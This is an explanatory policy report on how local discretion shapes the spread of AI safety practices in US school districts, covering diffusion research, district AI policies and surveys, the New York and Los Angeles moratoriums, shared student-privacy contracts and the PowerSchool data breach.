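# How Local Discretion in Schools, Clinics and Councils Shapes the Spread of AI Safety Practices

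## Who decides, and what it means for a safety practice to spread

Schools, hospitals, clinics and local councils use artificial intelligence to mark essays, predict which patients will deteriorate, write up consultations and answer residents' questions. In some places each institution chooses its own tools and precautions, while in others a ministry, regulator or funder makes some or all of those choices for everyone. An institution's discretion is its authority to decide whether to adopt a tool and which safeguards to apply. People have long argued about how much discretion schools and hospitals should have, and researchers worked out most of the useful ideas by studying other subjects, including smoking bans, school curricula and the ice trade in Oklahoma. The question is more urgent now because AI tools tend to arrive before the rules for using them. *As AI use in schools grows, lawmakers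 and districts scramble* (Stateline, June 2026) reported that many American pupils and teachers were already using widely available AI tools while state legislators and school districts were still catching up on policy.

### What counts as a safety practice

An AI safety practice is something an institution does to limit harm from an AI tool it uses. A hospital might test a sepsis-prediction tool on its own past patient records before nurses see its alerts. A school might forbid staff to type pupils' names into a chatbot, and a council might have an officer read every AI-drafted letter that refuses someone a benefit. Monitoring a tool's error rate after launch and reporting incidents are also safety practices.

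The institution that deploys an AI tool, such as a school, hospital, clinic, council or agency, does different safety work from the model's developer. A developer tests a model for dangerous abilities before release, trains it to refuse harmful requests and can retrain it when something goes wrong. The deploying institution can rarely change the model, and often has no dealings with the developer because it buys from a supplier that built a product on someone else's model. It does decide which tool to use, for which task and with whose data, and when to switch it off. It can also learn things about local conditions that the developer has no way of knowing, such as that one clinic's patients are much older than the people in the training data.

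Institutions can get assurance in several ways, which differ in how much work they take and whom the institution relies on. Local validation means testing a tool on the institution's own data or users, before or during use. It gives the most direct evidence and takes the most effort. Attestation takes little effort because the institution or the supplier simply declares that it meets a requirement, and nobody outside checks. In certification, an authorised body judges that a product meets a published standard. A buyer learns something from this about the product in general, but little about how it will behave on a particular ward. A pooled assessment is one evaluation of a product that many institutions reuse.

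Pooling matters because of the capacity gap, the difference in safety practice between institutions with more money, staff and expertise and those with less. A rural clinic with one part-time IT worker can read an assessment that it could not have carried out itself. But pooling also increases the risk of correlated failure, in which one defect or breach harms many institutions at once because they share a supplier or an assessment.

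### From free choice to full mandate

At one end of the range, local institutions choose freely. The Montana School Boards Association released "boilerplate" AI policy language in autumn 2025, and GovTech's *Montana School Boards Gradually Adopt AI Guidelines* (2026) describes districts in Missoula, Florence and Stevensville deciding how much of it to adopt and what to change. Next on the range is advisory guidance, in which a higher authority makes recommendations that institutions are free to ignore. Many US states have taken this route. Chalkbeat's *States urge schools to use AI, but leave teachers on their own* (2026) reports that they promote AI in schools while teachers fight AI cheating without adequate support.

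An authority can also require each institution to have a policy and leave most of the content open. The Ohio Revised Code's section *Artificial intelligence policy* (2025) required the state education department to publish a model policy by the end of 2025 and every school district to adopt a policy by 1 July 2026. A district may adopt the model. *AI Model Policy for Ohio Districts and Schools*, from the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce, lists a process for evaluating AI tools from outside vendors among the matters to consider, and such a process is a safeguard if a district builds one.

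Conditional funding leaves an institution formally free to refuse but makes refusal expensive. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) gives the standard American example, in which the threat of losing federal highway money pushed states to lower speed limits and raise drinking ages. Product certification makes the supplier responsible for meeting the standard. In US health care, federally authorised bodies test health-record software against published criteria, and hospitals choose among the products that pass.

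The full mandate is at the far end, where a higher authority decides and the institution complies. Florida's Board of Education has done this for one safeguard. Saunders (2026) reported in *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission* that, under the board's new rules, parents must opt in before pupils in public and charter schools interact directly with AI teaching tools. South Korea's government, by contrast, set out to put AI textbooks into schools and later withdrew the requirement.

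The Florida and Korean examples are both mandates, but Florida's requires a precaution, while Korea's required the use of a product. People who argue about "mandating AI" or "regulating AI in schools" often confuse the two kinds of mandate, which matters because an authority can order either without the other. Ohio's law mandates only safeguards. As GovTech noted when it passed, schools need not teach with AI, but every district must work out how people may use it responsibly. A government that requires or pays for a tool but says little about checking it speeds up the tool's spread and leaves the safeguards unchanged.

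### How a practice travels

Diffusion is the spread of a tool or practice from one institution to others over time. Gilardi (2016) argues that diffusion is a process, not an outcome. If two hundred districts end up with the same rule against entering pupil data into chatbots, they may have copied one another, obeyed the same state government, or reacted separately to the same news story. Observers can't tell which from the matching rules alone.

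Shipan and Volden followed the 675 American cities with at least 50,000 residents from 1975 to 2000 and recorded when each one restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to cigarettes. They then tested for four mechanisms by which these restrictions might have spread and tried to distinguish among them.

Learning means officials adopt a policy after seeing it succeed elsewhere. Each ten-percentage-point rise in the share of a state's population already living under a law restricting smoking was associated with a 49% rise in the odds that another city would pass one. Economic competition means officials worry about losing business to their neighbours, for example when diners drive to the next town to smoke. A city with three equally large neighbours that lacked the law had 14% lower odds of passing it than a city with no near neighbours.

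Imitation resembles learning, but the imitator cares about who acted and ignores how the action turned out. Shipan and Volden compare it to jumping off the garage roof because your older brother did. When they tested imitation by itself, a city whose nearest larger neighbour had a law was three times as likely to pass one. Much of that effect turned out to be learning, and when they included all four mechanisms in the same model, the increase in likelihood for a city of 50,000 people fell to 59%.

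Higher levels of government can block safeguards as well as require them, and in these data their coercion mostly stopped cities from acting. Where a state barred its cities from passing their own smoking laws, the odds of a local law dropped by 94%. Such bans were an explicit strategy of the tobacco industry, which preferred to fight smoking laws in state capitals.

The imitation effect shrank as city size grew, falling to 34% for a city of half a million and disappearing at around 1.2 million, while larger cities responded more strongly to experience elsewhere. The measured effect also fell by nearly half after two years. If school districts and clinics behave like cities, the small ones will tend to copy a prestigious neighbour's AI policy soon after it is adopted, if they copy it at all.

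Shipan and Volden could not observe learning directly, so they measured the opportunity to learn. They justified this by arguing that smoking laws had good research behind them and that cities seldom repealed them. They conceded that without such evidence it would be harder to say what cities had learned. Most AI safeguards in schools and councils lack that evidence, since hardly anyone has measured whether they reduce harm. When one district adopts another's policy, imitation is therefore a safer guess than learning. Competition probably matters less than it did for restaurant smoking laws, though suppliers could be slower to deal with a hospital that demands more tests than its neighbours.

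Sociologists have a second account, which starts from organisations instead of policies. In *The iron cage revisited* (2000, first published in 1983), DiMaggio and Powell asked why organisations in the same field grow so alike even as the people running them try to change them. They name three processes. Coercive pressure comes from the state and other bodies that an organisation depends on, typically for money. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, when vague goals or poorly understood technology lead organisations to copy others. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members train together and carry the same idea of good practice from job to job.

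Two of these overlap with Shipan and Volden's coercion and imitation. The third, the professional route, may matter a good deal for AI, because a hospital's informatics staff or a district's technology director often hears about a safeguard from colleagues elsewhere long before a regulator mentions it. A practice can spread through any of the three processes whether or not it works.

### When the policy and the work come apart

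Decoupling is a gap between an institution's formal policy and what its staff do. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) introduced the idea, with schools and hospitals among its main examples.

Meyer and Rowan argue that governments, professions and the public expect a respectable organisation to have certain offices, programmes and rules. Having them brings legitimacy and money, whether or not they improve the work. But rules written for everybody fit particular cases badly. A government's curriculum, for example, may not suit the pupils in the room. Close inspection would put the misfit on record, so managers inspect lightly and trust professionals to do the work, and outsiders trust the managers in the same way. They call this the logic of confidence. As a result, organisations look much the same on paper but vary widely in practice.

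They offered this as theory, with illustrations, and did not measure how common it is. Decoupling is also not the same as fraud, since a teacher who quietly departs from an unsuitable curriculum may be doing the job well. But a safeguard has value only if somebody carries it out. Boxenbaum and Jonsson, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, say organisations decouple when outside expectations conflict with the demands of the task or with one another. On a busy afternoon, a rule that a clinician must review every AI-written note conflicts with the demands of the task. The rule stays in force, but the clinician clicks "approve" without reviewing the note.

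The law firm KJK warned in *Ohio's July 1, 2026 School AI Policy Deadline* (2026) that adopting the state's model policy would make a district compliant but would not, by itself, make it safe. It thought the gap between compliance and safety was widest in special education. Conversely, a careful teacher in a district with no AI policy may check everything, and a count of policies will miss that teacher.

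### The case for local choice and the case for central rules

Oklahoma once required a licence to open an ice plant, and officials could refuse one where a town already had enough ice. The US Supreme Court struck the law down in 1932 in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, writing that a single state could serve as a laboratory and try new social and economic experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". He was claiming both that others would learn from the experiment and that its failure would stay local.

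Another economic argument for local discretion is that a single national level of any service is a compromise among people who want different amounts of it, and local officials know more about what their own residents need. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) cites a Norwegian reform that relaxed the rules on how localities divided their grant money. Spending then began to follow local demand. For AI, the equivalent would be a district with many recent immigrants testing a translation tool that its neighbours have no reason to test.

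The laboratory claim has held up less well. Andrews (2015), describing work by the Stanford economist Steven Callander, explains that experiments cost money, so a state that can copy a neighbour's success for nothing may prefer to wait. Governments also don't reliably act on the experiments they do run. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) studied 30 US cities that had run 73 randomised trials of changes to their communications with residents. The cities adopted the tested change in 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence was a poor predictor of which changes they adopted. The best predictor was whether the trial had modified a communication the city already used. Letters to residents are very different from clinical software, but the finding gives some reason to doubt that good AI safeguards will spread on their merits.

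The claim that local discretion contains mistakes depends on whether the choices are really separate. If a thousand districts freely choose the same supplier, they run the same shared risk as they would if a central authority ordered one product for everybody, but that risk is less obvious.

The first argument for central rules is economies of scale. A thorough check costs a small institution about as much as a large one, so small institutions check less. The second is equal protection, the principle that a patient's safety should not depend on which county they are in. The third, which economists have analysed most closely, is spillovers, which occur when one community's spending benefits or harms its neighbours. Agrawal and colleagues set out Wallace Oates's 1972 reasoning that a locality that counts only its own benefits will provide too little of anything that also helps others. For example,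 a hospital that tests a widely sold tool and publishes the faults it finds pays the whole cost, while other hospitals share the benefit. Oates's remedy was a matching grant, in which central government pays part of the local cost, and a larger part where spillovers are larger.

In 2003, Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate modelled two communities that value a public good differently. They found that local choice is better unless spillovers between the communities are so strong that the loss from underprovision exceeds the gain from matching local wishes. They first assumed that the centre must treat both places alike. When they dropped that assumption, they found much the same cut-off, but a legislature could now favour the places whose representatives hold power.

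Applied to AI, the rule suggests different answers for different safeguards. Testing the security of a product that thousands of schools use has large spillovers and needs to be done well only once, while deciding whether twelve-year-olds in one town should use it for homework has small spillovers. Much of the disagreement is over cases in between, such as a test for bias, where nobody is sure how far one hospital's result applies to another.

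### Three questions to ask of any case

Whether the tool spread, whether the safety practice spread, and whether anyone carried out the practice are separate questions, but people often answer one and believe they have answered all three.

The spread of a tool and the spread of a safety practice need different evidence. Purchase records, log-ins and surveys can show that a tool has spread. For a safety practice, researchers usually count formal records such as policies, contracts and register entries. In Ohio, the share of school districts with an AI policy should be near 100%, because state law requires one. Yet Haq (2026) found in *How are central Ohio school districts implementing the state's AI policy requirement?* that each district was implementing the requirement in its own way. A count of policies would not distinguish a district that vets every vendor from one that filed the template.

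To answer the third question, someone has to check audit logs, how often reviewers overrule the tool, and what happened after an incident. Meyer and Rowan's theory gives a reason to expect little evidence of this sort, because an institution that depends on confidence risks losing that confidence by checking.

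## United States school districts: 13,000 separate decisions on AI

The United States has more than 13,000 public school districts, and in most states each one decides which AI tools its schools use and what precautions to take. According to Orbach in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, federal and state governments have little control over districts. The federal government provides about 8% of public school funding and mostly keeps to civil rights, equity and broad oversight. States regulate more, but unevenly. For example, nineteen keep lists of approved textbooks, while the others give districts, schools and teachers more freedom to choose. Local administrators and elected officials run the schools from day to day.

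The federal government has, if anything, reduced its role. A presidential order encourages AI education, and older federal laws restrict the information schools may disclose about pupils and companies may collect from young children. But the Trump administration abolished the Education Department's Office of Educational Technology, which, K-12 Dive reported, had promoted equal access to technology for three decades and published advice on using AI responsibly.

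*Teachers Say Lack of AI Guidance Is a Major Problem* (Langreo, 2026) reports that 36 state education departments, including Puerto Rico's, have published AI guidance, and that at least seven states require districts by law to develop AI policies. The Center on Reinventing Public Education, a research centre at Arizona State University, surveyed and interviewed staff at the state agencies. Its report *Leading Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes most states' efforts as ad hoc, fragmented and slower than the change in classrooms.

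Districts often leave the decision to individual teachers. A teacher with a free chatbot account can also start using AI without asking anybody, so far more than 13,000 people make decisions about AI in American schools.

### Orbach's collective action problem

Orbach argues that this arrangement slows the spread of generative AI because schools face a collective action problem. They would gain if many of them moved together, but a school that moves first pays more and gets less. Only the richest schools can afford custom teaching materials, so most buy standard products, which leaves a school that rebuilds its teaching around AI with few ready-made products to choose from. Its courses also may not fit what other schools, universities and employers expect, a problem for pupils who need to be able to change schools and who take the same college entrance tests.

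Once enough schools have switched, the same pressures push the remaining schools to follow, because suppliers build for the new market and educational standards adapt. Orbach calls this point critical mass and cites the internet as a precedent. Schools reached critical mass in the mid-1990s, and classroom internet access then grew twentyfold by 2000. Orbach expects AI to reach critical mass slowly and unequally without help, partly because a quarter of schools still lack high-speed internet. Orbach proposes investment in poorer schools and a flexible national standard that the federal government would encourage through grants or information campaigns rather than impose.

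Individual teachers have taken up AI quickly, despite the worry about slow adoption. Surveys by RAND, a research organisation, show that the share of English, maths and science teachers using AI for planning or teaching rose from about a quarter in the 2023–24 school year to 53% in spring 2025. Orbach was writing about the curriculum, where deep changes are still rare, but individual teachers and pupils didn't need a critical mass to start using AI. A teacher can try a chatbot in a free period, but safeguards take much longer because a district's lawyers and IT staff have to check what the supplier does with pupils' data.

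The argument carries over to safety practices only in part. A district that stops its staff pasting special education records into a public chatbot protects its own pupils even if no other district does the same. The duplicated effort does carry over, since hundreds of districts may each pay to examine the same product and, as with Oates's spillovers, gain nothing by sharing what they find. Critical mass matters mainly in bargaining. A supplier can ignore one district that wants stricter terms but will find it harder to ignore several hundred that want the same ones, which is the reasoning behind shared privacy contracts.

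Some evidence of the duplication comes from Virginia, where researchers interviewed nine leaders in seven districts in summer 2025 for George Mason University's *District Leaders Navigate AI Governance and Equity on Uneven Ground* (2026). One leader described a process in which a committee checks a teacher's request for cost, feasibility and overlap with existing tools, an instructional coordinator writes a letter explaining the need, and lawyers negotiate the contract. In another district, ten staff review generative AI tools every year and are starting to rank them as low, medium or high risk. A mid-sized district formed a committee of 40 educators to test the ten tools it was considering, and one leader's district blocks all AI tools on its network until it approves them.

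Each district designed its own safeguards. The leaders wanted the state to vet tools centrally, partly because one district may approve a tool that its neighbour forbids. Nine interviews are too few to show how common such safeguards are, and the researchers chose districts already working on AI, so the typical American district probably does less.

Other schools have put off writing a policy. An assistant principal at Streator Township High School in Illinois told Langreo that the school had no formal guidance because its leaders expected the state board to issue some and did not want to write a policy twice. Meanwhile, some of its teachers told their managers that they felt lost. Waiting is sensible for one school, but it resembles the problem Callander identified in state policy experiments, where each government does better by letting another go first.

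Delaware's education secretary, Cindy Marten, told a webinar covered in GovTech's *School Districts Prioritize AI Governance, Not Adoption Speed* that the state is developing an "assurance lab" to evaluate AI tools and share good practice, so that its 19 districts don't each have to. A mistake by the lab could affect every district that relies on it. The lab was still a plan when Marten described it, and a state with 19 districts can coordinate them far more easily than one with a thousand.

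A large district can manage without such a lab. Before starting pilots in 30 schools, Charlotte-Mecklenburg Schools in North Carolina collected views from roughly 10,000 pupils, relatives and staff and wrote its policies and security safeguards. Each school had to name the problem it wanted to solve, document what it did and measure the result. Few small districts could copy that procedure.

### What surveys of districts and principals found

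RAND surveyed a nationally representative sample of 231 school districts about AI in autumn 2023, according to its report *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms*. A year later, it surveyed about 300 districts and weighted the answers to represent all public school districts. *More Teachers Than Ever Before Are Trained on AI* (Banerji, 2025) reports that the share of districts that had trained teachers on generative AI rose from 23% to 48% between the two surveys. In 2024, 67% of low-poverty districts had provided this training, compared with 39% of high-poverty districts.

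RAND also projected from districts' plans that nearly all low-poverty districts but only six in ten high-poverty ones would have trained their teachers by autumn 2025. Such plans are a weak guide, since in autumn 2023 they implied that 60% of districts would have trained teachers by the end of that school year, but only 48% had done so by the following autumn.

It is also doubtful how much of this training counts as a safety practice. RAND's researchers interviewed 14 district leaders, and 11 had put together their own sessions from material by technology companies such as Google and by education organisations. Thirteen of the 14 made attendance voluntary. The sessions covered how AI works and its limits, but much of the aim was to calm teachers' fears, and some districts ran "play" sessions in which teachers tried out a chatbot. Melissa Diliberti, a lead researcher on the study, warned that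 content and quality could differ between districts. A district that spent a day on protecting pupils' data and one that emailed tips for writing lesson plans would both count towards the 48%.

*Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals*, by Kaufman, Woo and colleagues, reports a separate RAND survey of 3,631 principals in spring 2024, again weighted to be nationally representative. Only 18% said their school or district had provided any policy or guidance on AI for teachers, pupils or other staff. The figure was 25% in the lowest-poverty schools, where fewer than a quarter of pupils qualify for free or reduced-price lunches, and 13% in the highest-poverty schools, where at least three-quarters do. Another 23% of principals said a policy was on the way. Those in the poorest schools were less likely to say so, so the researchers suggested that the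 gap might widen.

These are principals' own reports, and the questionnaire did not define AI, so some may have had ordinary software in mind. The comparison by poverty also doesn't adjust for other differences between schools. But the separate survey of districts showed a gap in the same direction, so the gap is unlikely to be an artifact of one questionnaire.

Kaufman and colleagues also asked principals where they looked for advice on using AI in their own jobs. Other principals were the most common source, at 39%, followed by district staff and professional associations, at 22% each. This fits the idea from the study of organisations that practices spread through professional networks. But these networks are unequal. In the lowest-poverty schools, 48% of principals had turned to other principals, compared with 34% in the highest-poverty schools, where 37% had never sought advice from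 anyone. Safeguards that spread by word of mouth will therefore tend to reach the highest-poverty schools last.

By spring 2025 AI policies had become more common. RAND's surveys for that school year drew more than 16,000 responses from pupils, parents, teachers, principals and district leaders. According to eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace* (2026), 45% of principals reported a policy on AI use, close to the 41% who a year earlier had either provided guidance or were drafting it. Only 34% of teachers reported a policy on AI and academic integrity, and 35% of district leaders said their schools trained pupils to use AI. A later RAND survey, covered in eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026), questioned more than 1,000 pupils and students in December 2025, so it does not update the policy figures.

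Teachers report fewer rules than principals do. Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,069 teachers in February and March 2026. Langreo reports that 82% had received no formal guidance on using AI in their work, with 48% receiving only informal guidance and 34% none. Most had no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback (58%) or for tutoring (69%). *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026) takes its 6% figure from Stanford University's AI Index, which also found that half of schools had no policy.

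The principals' 45% and the teachers' 82% need not conflict, because principals were asked whether a policy exists and teachers were asked whether anyone had formally told them how to use AI in their own work. A school's teachers may never have read its policy, and policies that hardly mention teachers are common.

### What 122 policies say

*Study: The National AI Policy Landscape in K–12 Education* (Britten, 2026) draws on public documents, including board policies, handbooks and official websites, from 122 districts, charter schools and individual schools in 38 states. Britten's team placed each organisation on a five-level scale, from the most welcoming to the most restrictive. The percentages below are Britten's, and the counts are calculated from them.

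| Level | What the policy does | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pro-innovation | Promotes AI, provides tools to pupils and staff, and teaches about AI in the curriculum | 3.3% | 4 |
| 2. Guided integration | Sets out approved uses in a formal framework that covers privacy and ethics | 27.9% | 34 |
| 3. Conditional | Allows AI only when the teacher authorises it | 44.3% | 54 |
| 4. Restrictive | Limits use tightly, or to vetted tools, and stresses penalties for cheating | 17.2% | 21 |
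| 5. Prohibited | Bans AI or treats its use as academic dishonesty | 7.4% | 9 |

The largest group lets teachers decide, so two pupils in the same building may work under opposite rules. Britten interprets the scale as running from leadership to hesitation and sees a ban as a way to gain time. But the scale does not measure safety. The definition of level 4, near the restrictive end, includes limiting pupils to vetted tools, which is a safeguard. A level 5 school may ban pupils from using AI and have no rule about what its staff upload.

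Staff may well pose a greater risk than pupils. Britten reports that this was true in most of the districts the team worked with that year. Staff had shared pupils' special education plans and evaluations with AI tools without removing identifying details, and had uploaded copyrighted curriculum material to personal accounts. Yet 65% of the policy documents list pupils as their main audience, 22% address both pupils and staff, and just one organisation has a policy mainly for staff. Most of the documents deal with cheating, and they rarely specify who checks suppliers or what teachers may type into a chatbot.

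Britten also found that 63% of the 122 organisations (about 77) are in states with official AI guidance, but only 15.6% of the 122 (19) cite it, or roughly a quarter of those that could. Citation is a crude sign of influence, because a district can copy paragraphs from a state document without acknowledging it, or cite the document and ignore its advice. Still, districts in states with guidance were not reliably more welcoming to AI than the others, which suggests that the guidance has had a modest effect at most. Langreo's interviews suggest one reason, as Joseph South, of the training organisation ISTE+ASCD, said that state guidelines tend to be too broad, or to address policy more than practice, and that district leaders have to translate them for their staff.

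### Does a legal requirement work better than advice?

Britten concludes that local policy follows when state guidance becomes a legal mandate, and that adoption is patchy when guidance stays advisory. This may well be right, but the study gives no figures comparing states with mandates to states with advisory guidance, and its design was poorly suited to producing a convincing comparison.

The sample is not random, and Britten calls it a structured snapshot. It averages about three organisations per state, which is too few to describe any one state, let alone to compare states by the kind of law they have. Texas, for example, scores exactly 5.0, which means every Texan organisation in the sample had a ban, but it would be surprising if all of the state's thousand or so districts did.

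A second weakness, more serious for this claim, is that the sample includes only places with a policy. All 122 organisations received a level, so each had published something the researchers could code. The sample therefore cannot show whether mandates cause more places to have a policy. States that pass such laws may also differ in other ways. Their legislators may be responding to districts that were already writing rules.

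Ohio should provide better evidence because it required districts to adopt a policy by 1 July 2026. In Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds*, RAND economist Christopher Doss contrasted Ohio with the nearly 30 other states that had issued guidance, of which he said "there's nothing binding about them". Britten's study came out only twelve days after Ohio's deadline, so it offers little evidence of what the requirement changed. It found that Ohio was among the Midwestern states with substantial shares of restrictive or prohibitive policies, and that the Midwest had the most restrictive average of any region.

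Haq gives the best account so far of what districts did, and found that those in central Ohio each went their own way. Even so, the law should almost eliminate the gap that Kaufman and colleagues found between rich and poor schools in Ohio, at least for formal policy, because a poor district with no spare staff can meet the deadline as easily as a rich one by adopting the state's model policy. But districts would still have to pay for people to check a supplier's security or train teachers. If researchers repeated the RAND questions in Ohio, they might find that nearly every district has a policy but the difference in training remains. A fair test of the mandate would follow similar districts in states with and without such a law, from before the deadline to well after it, and record what they do about suppliers and staff.

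Clear rules may have benefits that a count does not measure. Justin Wax, a junior high school principal in Louisiana, told Langreo that such structures free teachers, because they can see at once what is acceptable without asking permission. The guidance Louisiana published in August 2024 shows that advice can have this effect too, at least where a principal adopts it.

### New York City and Los Angeles restrict pupils' use

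The two largest districts in the country have now restricted AI twice. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022, a few weeks after its release, and New York City blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon did the same (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor wanted to embrace the chatbot, and by August the Los Angeles superintendent was considering a looser policy. In March 2024 Los Angeles launched its own AI platform for pupils, called Ed, which later failed (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*).

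In March 2026 New York proposed a traffic-light system for rating the risk of each use of AI. Almost all pupil use was rated yellow, which left the decision to teachers, much like Britten's level 3. Parents objected strongly, and the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, conceded that the draft had "missed the mark". The district then paused software purchases over the summer. On 2 September it issued a policy for the 2026–27 school year that bans pupil-facing AI from kindergarten to eighth grade, when pupils are about 13, and allows high school pupils a limited set of approved tools.

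Later the same day, Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI on district devices for all of its roughly 378,000 pupils. Dale (2026), in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, reported that software was already blocking the tools on pupils' laptops and tablets, and that the announcement surprised both the school board and parents. One campaign group had come to ask for a ban and had to rewrite its speeches to give thanks instead.

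The two decisions are similar, but their timing makes it unlikely that one district copied the other. Both followed months of pressure from local groups of parents and teachers, who shared worries about pupils' data, wellbeing and learning. Gilardi's distinction between process and outcome implies that similar policies can come from similar pressures.

The restrictions are a strong safeguard on school laptops, where software blocks the tools and busy teachers don't have to remember a rule, but they have no effect on pupils' own phones. New York's coalition of campaigners complained that the new policy restricts staff use only lightly and includes no measures for evaluating tools, much the same gaps that Britten found elsewhere. A year's pause gives both districts time to fill them.

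It is still uncertain whether other districts will copy them. Merod (2026), in *A summer of AI bans in schools*, reported that some education technology experts feared ripple effects across the country, but Mills Rodrigo noted in early September that the vast majority of districts were less restrictive. In 2023, several large districts blocked ChatGPT within weeks of New York and Los Angeles, which gives the experts some support, but those districts may equally have been reacting to the same chatbot and the same headlines. Shipan and Volden's smoking study found that larger neighbours influenced small cities most and that this influence faded with time, which suggests that any copying would appear soon, and mostly in smaller districts near the two cities.

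The new restrictions may also last longer than the 2023 bans, which the districts dropped within months. Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition if either district tries to loosen its rules. In New York, some of the campaigners already want the restrictions extended to high schools.

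## Student data: shared contracts and the PowerSchool breach

School districts had to protect pupils' data from software suppliers long before they had to think about chatbots, and then too each district started out buying for itself. Researchers at Fordham University used public-records laws to collect a sample of districts' contracts. Reidenberg told a US House committee that they found 95% of the districts relied on cloud services, for tasks ranging from analysing test results to taking cafeteria payments. Federal law and many state laws require particular clauses in such contracts. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First National Model Student Data Privacy Agreement Launches*, schools and companies had long struggled to write contracts that protected the data and suited both sides.

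### One contract that many districts can sign

The Student Data Privacy Consortium, a group of districts, state agencies and software suppliers, released its first national model contract in the summer of 2020. The *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement*, which the lawyer Mark Williams wrote with the consortium's members, lets the supplier use pupils' data only for the service the district bought. The supplier may not sell the data. It must follow a recognised security framework, carry out a yearly security audit or assessment, normally report a breach within 72 hours of confirming it, and delete the data within 60 days of the agreement ending.

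To use a product, a district works with the supplier to fill in the blanks in the shared contract, listing the kinds of data the product collects, such as test scores and bus stops. The other clauses are fixed, and anyone who wants to change them must use a separate version labelled as modified.

The supplier can also sign a page called the General Offer of Privacy Terms. Any other district can then get the same protections without negotiating, by signing the page and notifying the supplier. Wilson Language Training (2026), which sells reading programmes, made such an offer in May 2026 on the terms it had agreed with Delta County School District in Colorado. The Student Data Privacy Consortium's *General Offer of Privacy Terms* covers only privacy, so a joining district still has to agree a price.

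EdLaw's *National Data Privacy Agreement (NDPA)* says the consortium developed the contract with 28 state alliances, which are groups of districts that share privacy work. Wallis (2026), technology director of Vermont's Mount Mansfield district, says in *Testimony to the Vermont House Commerce Committee* that the state education agency pays for membership, so districts join free. Signed agreements go into a public register sorted by district and supplier (EdLaw, *Student Data Privacy Consortium (SDPC)*). An official whose teachers want a new maths app can look up whether a neighbouring district has already signed an agreement with the company.

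Wallis told the legislators that districts and suppliers had signed more than 275,000 of these agreements since 2016. That total does not show how many of the country's 13,000 or so districts take part. It averages about 21 agreements per district, while Mount Mansfield alone uses more than 110 software tools. Wallis also acknowledged that some Vermont districts oversee their software less closely than Mount Mansfield does. Still, the contract has spread widely for one that the consortium cannot require anyone to sign. Copying a neighbour's agreement takes a district almost no work, and the supplier negotiates only once.

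### What the contract does about AI

The latest version of the National Data Privacy Agreement (NDPA), 2.2, came out in November 2025, three years after ChatGPT, and has no provision on AI. It also does not contain the terms "machine learning" or "model training", according to EdLaw's guide to its clauses, *NDPA v2.2 Standard*.

Some of the general clauses still matter for AI. A supplier that may use pupils' data only to provide the service presumably cannot train a model for other customers on essays with names attached. But it may use de-identified data, meaning records without anything that could reasonably identify a pupil, for research and to improve its own products, which could well include training a model. The contract also covers only data, so a tutoring chatbot could repeatedly give wrong answers, or respond badly to a distressed child, without breaching it.

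A district that wants to forbid AI training on its pupils' data therefore has to add the term itself, typically in the state supplement or the separate service agreement. The supplement is an awkward place for it because *NDPA v2*, guidance from the consortium's parent body, the Access 4 Learning Community, limits supplements to terms that specific laws or regulations require.

Any future AI clause would also take years to reach every classroom. Each state alliance reviews a new version and plans its own move to it, as Access 4 Learning Community's *NDPA v2.1* explains, and existing agreements continue under the old text. The agreement Wallis attached to his testimony, for Corel's graphics software, dates from June 2023, uses version 1.0 and lasts three years.

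Some organisations address AI before the contract stage. MOREnet's *Vetting Process Flyer*, written for Missouri schools, tells staff to check whether an AI system is open or closed. An open system may need parental consent, and a closed one calls for the standard agreement.

### How the intruder got in

PowerSchool sells the student information system that many North American schools use to keep enrolment, attendance, medical alerts and family contacts. In December 2024 an intruder copied records from many of its customers. Much of the detail comes from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint Report* (2025), because 20 Ontario school boards and the province's education ministry had bought the system under separate contracts.

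PowerSchool's support staff used a portal called PowerSource to reach customers' databases and fix problems. The intruder used the login of a subcontractor who did this work from outside the United States and whose account had unusually broad permissions. PowerSchool's experts could not determine how the intruder got the login.

The missing control was multi-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity, such as a code or fingerprint, after the password. The student database required it, but the PowerSource portal did not require it of PowerSchool's own users, so anyone with a support worker's password could bypass it. PowerSchool said the portal was old and not designed for such checks. Company policy required multi-factor authentication only on systems that supported it, so it did not cover the portal.

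Each institution also chose whether PowerSchool's support staff could connect to its database. The connection was off by default. An institution could open it for chosen dates or leave it "always on", and many of the Ontario boards chose "always on". PowerSchool told the commissioner's office that the breach did not affect institutions without that setting. Two institutions kept the database on their own premises, but this did not protect them because the support connection worked in the same way.

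Between 19 and 28 December the intruder ran a script that copied two tables from each database, one of students and one of educators. The theft did not disrupt service, and PowerSchool learned of it only when a ransom demand arrived on 28 December. It told the Ontario institutions on 7 January, although some of their contracts required notice within 24, 48 or 72 hours of a breach being confirmed.

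The intrusion may have begun well before the December theft. Somebody used the same login between 16 August and 17 September 2024, but PowerSchool had not kept its logs long enough to show whether that person took any student data. Its investigators did not find enough evidence to link that person to the December theft. However, in *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions* (2025), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts says one man used stolen credentials from August to December.

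### Who lost data, and the second extortion

The most reliable figures are for Canada, where the breach affected about 5.2 million people, 3.86 million of them in Ontario. Alberta's Information and Privacy Commissioner opened 41 investigations into school boards and other schools, according to the commissioner's office in *Information and Privacy Commissioner comments on emerging developments regarding PowerSchool cybersecurity incident*.

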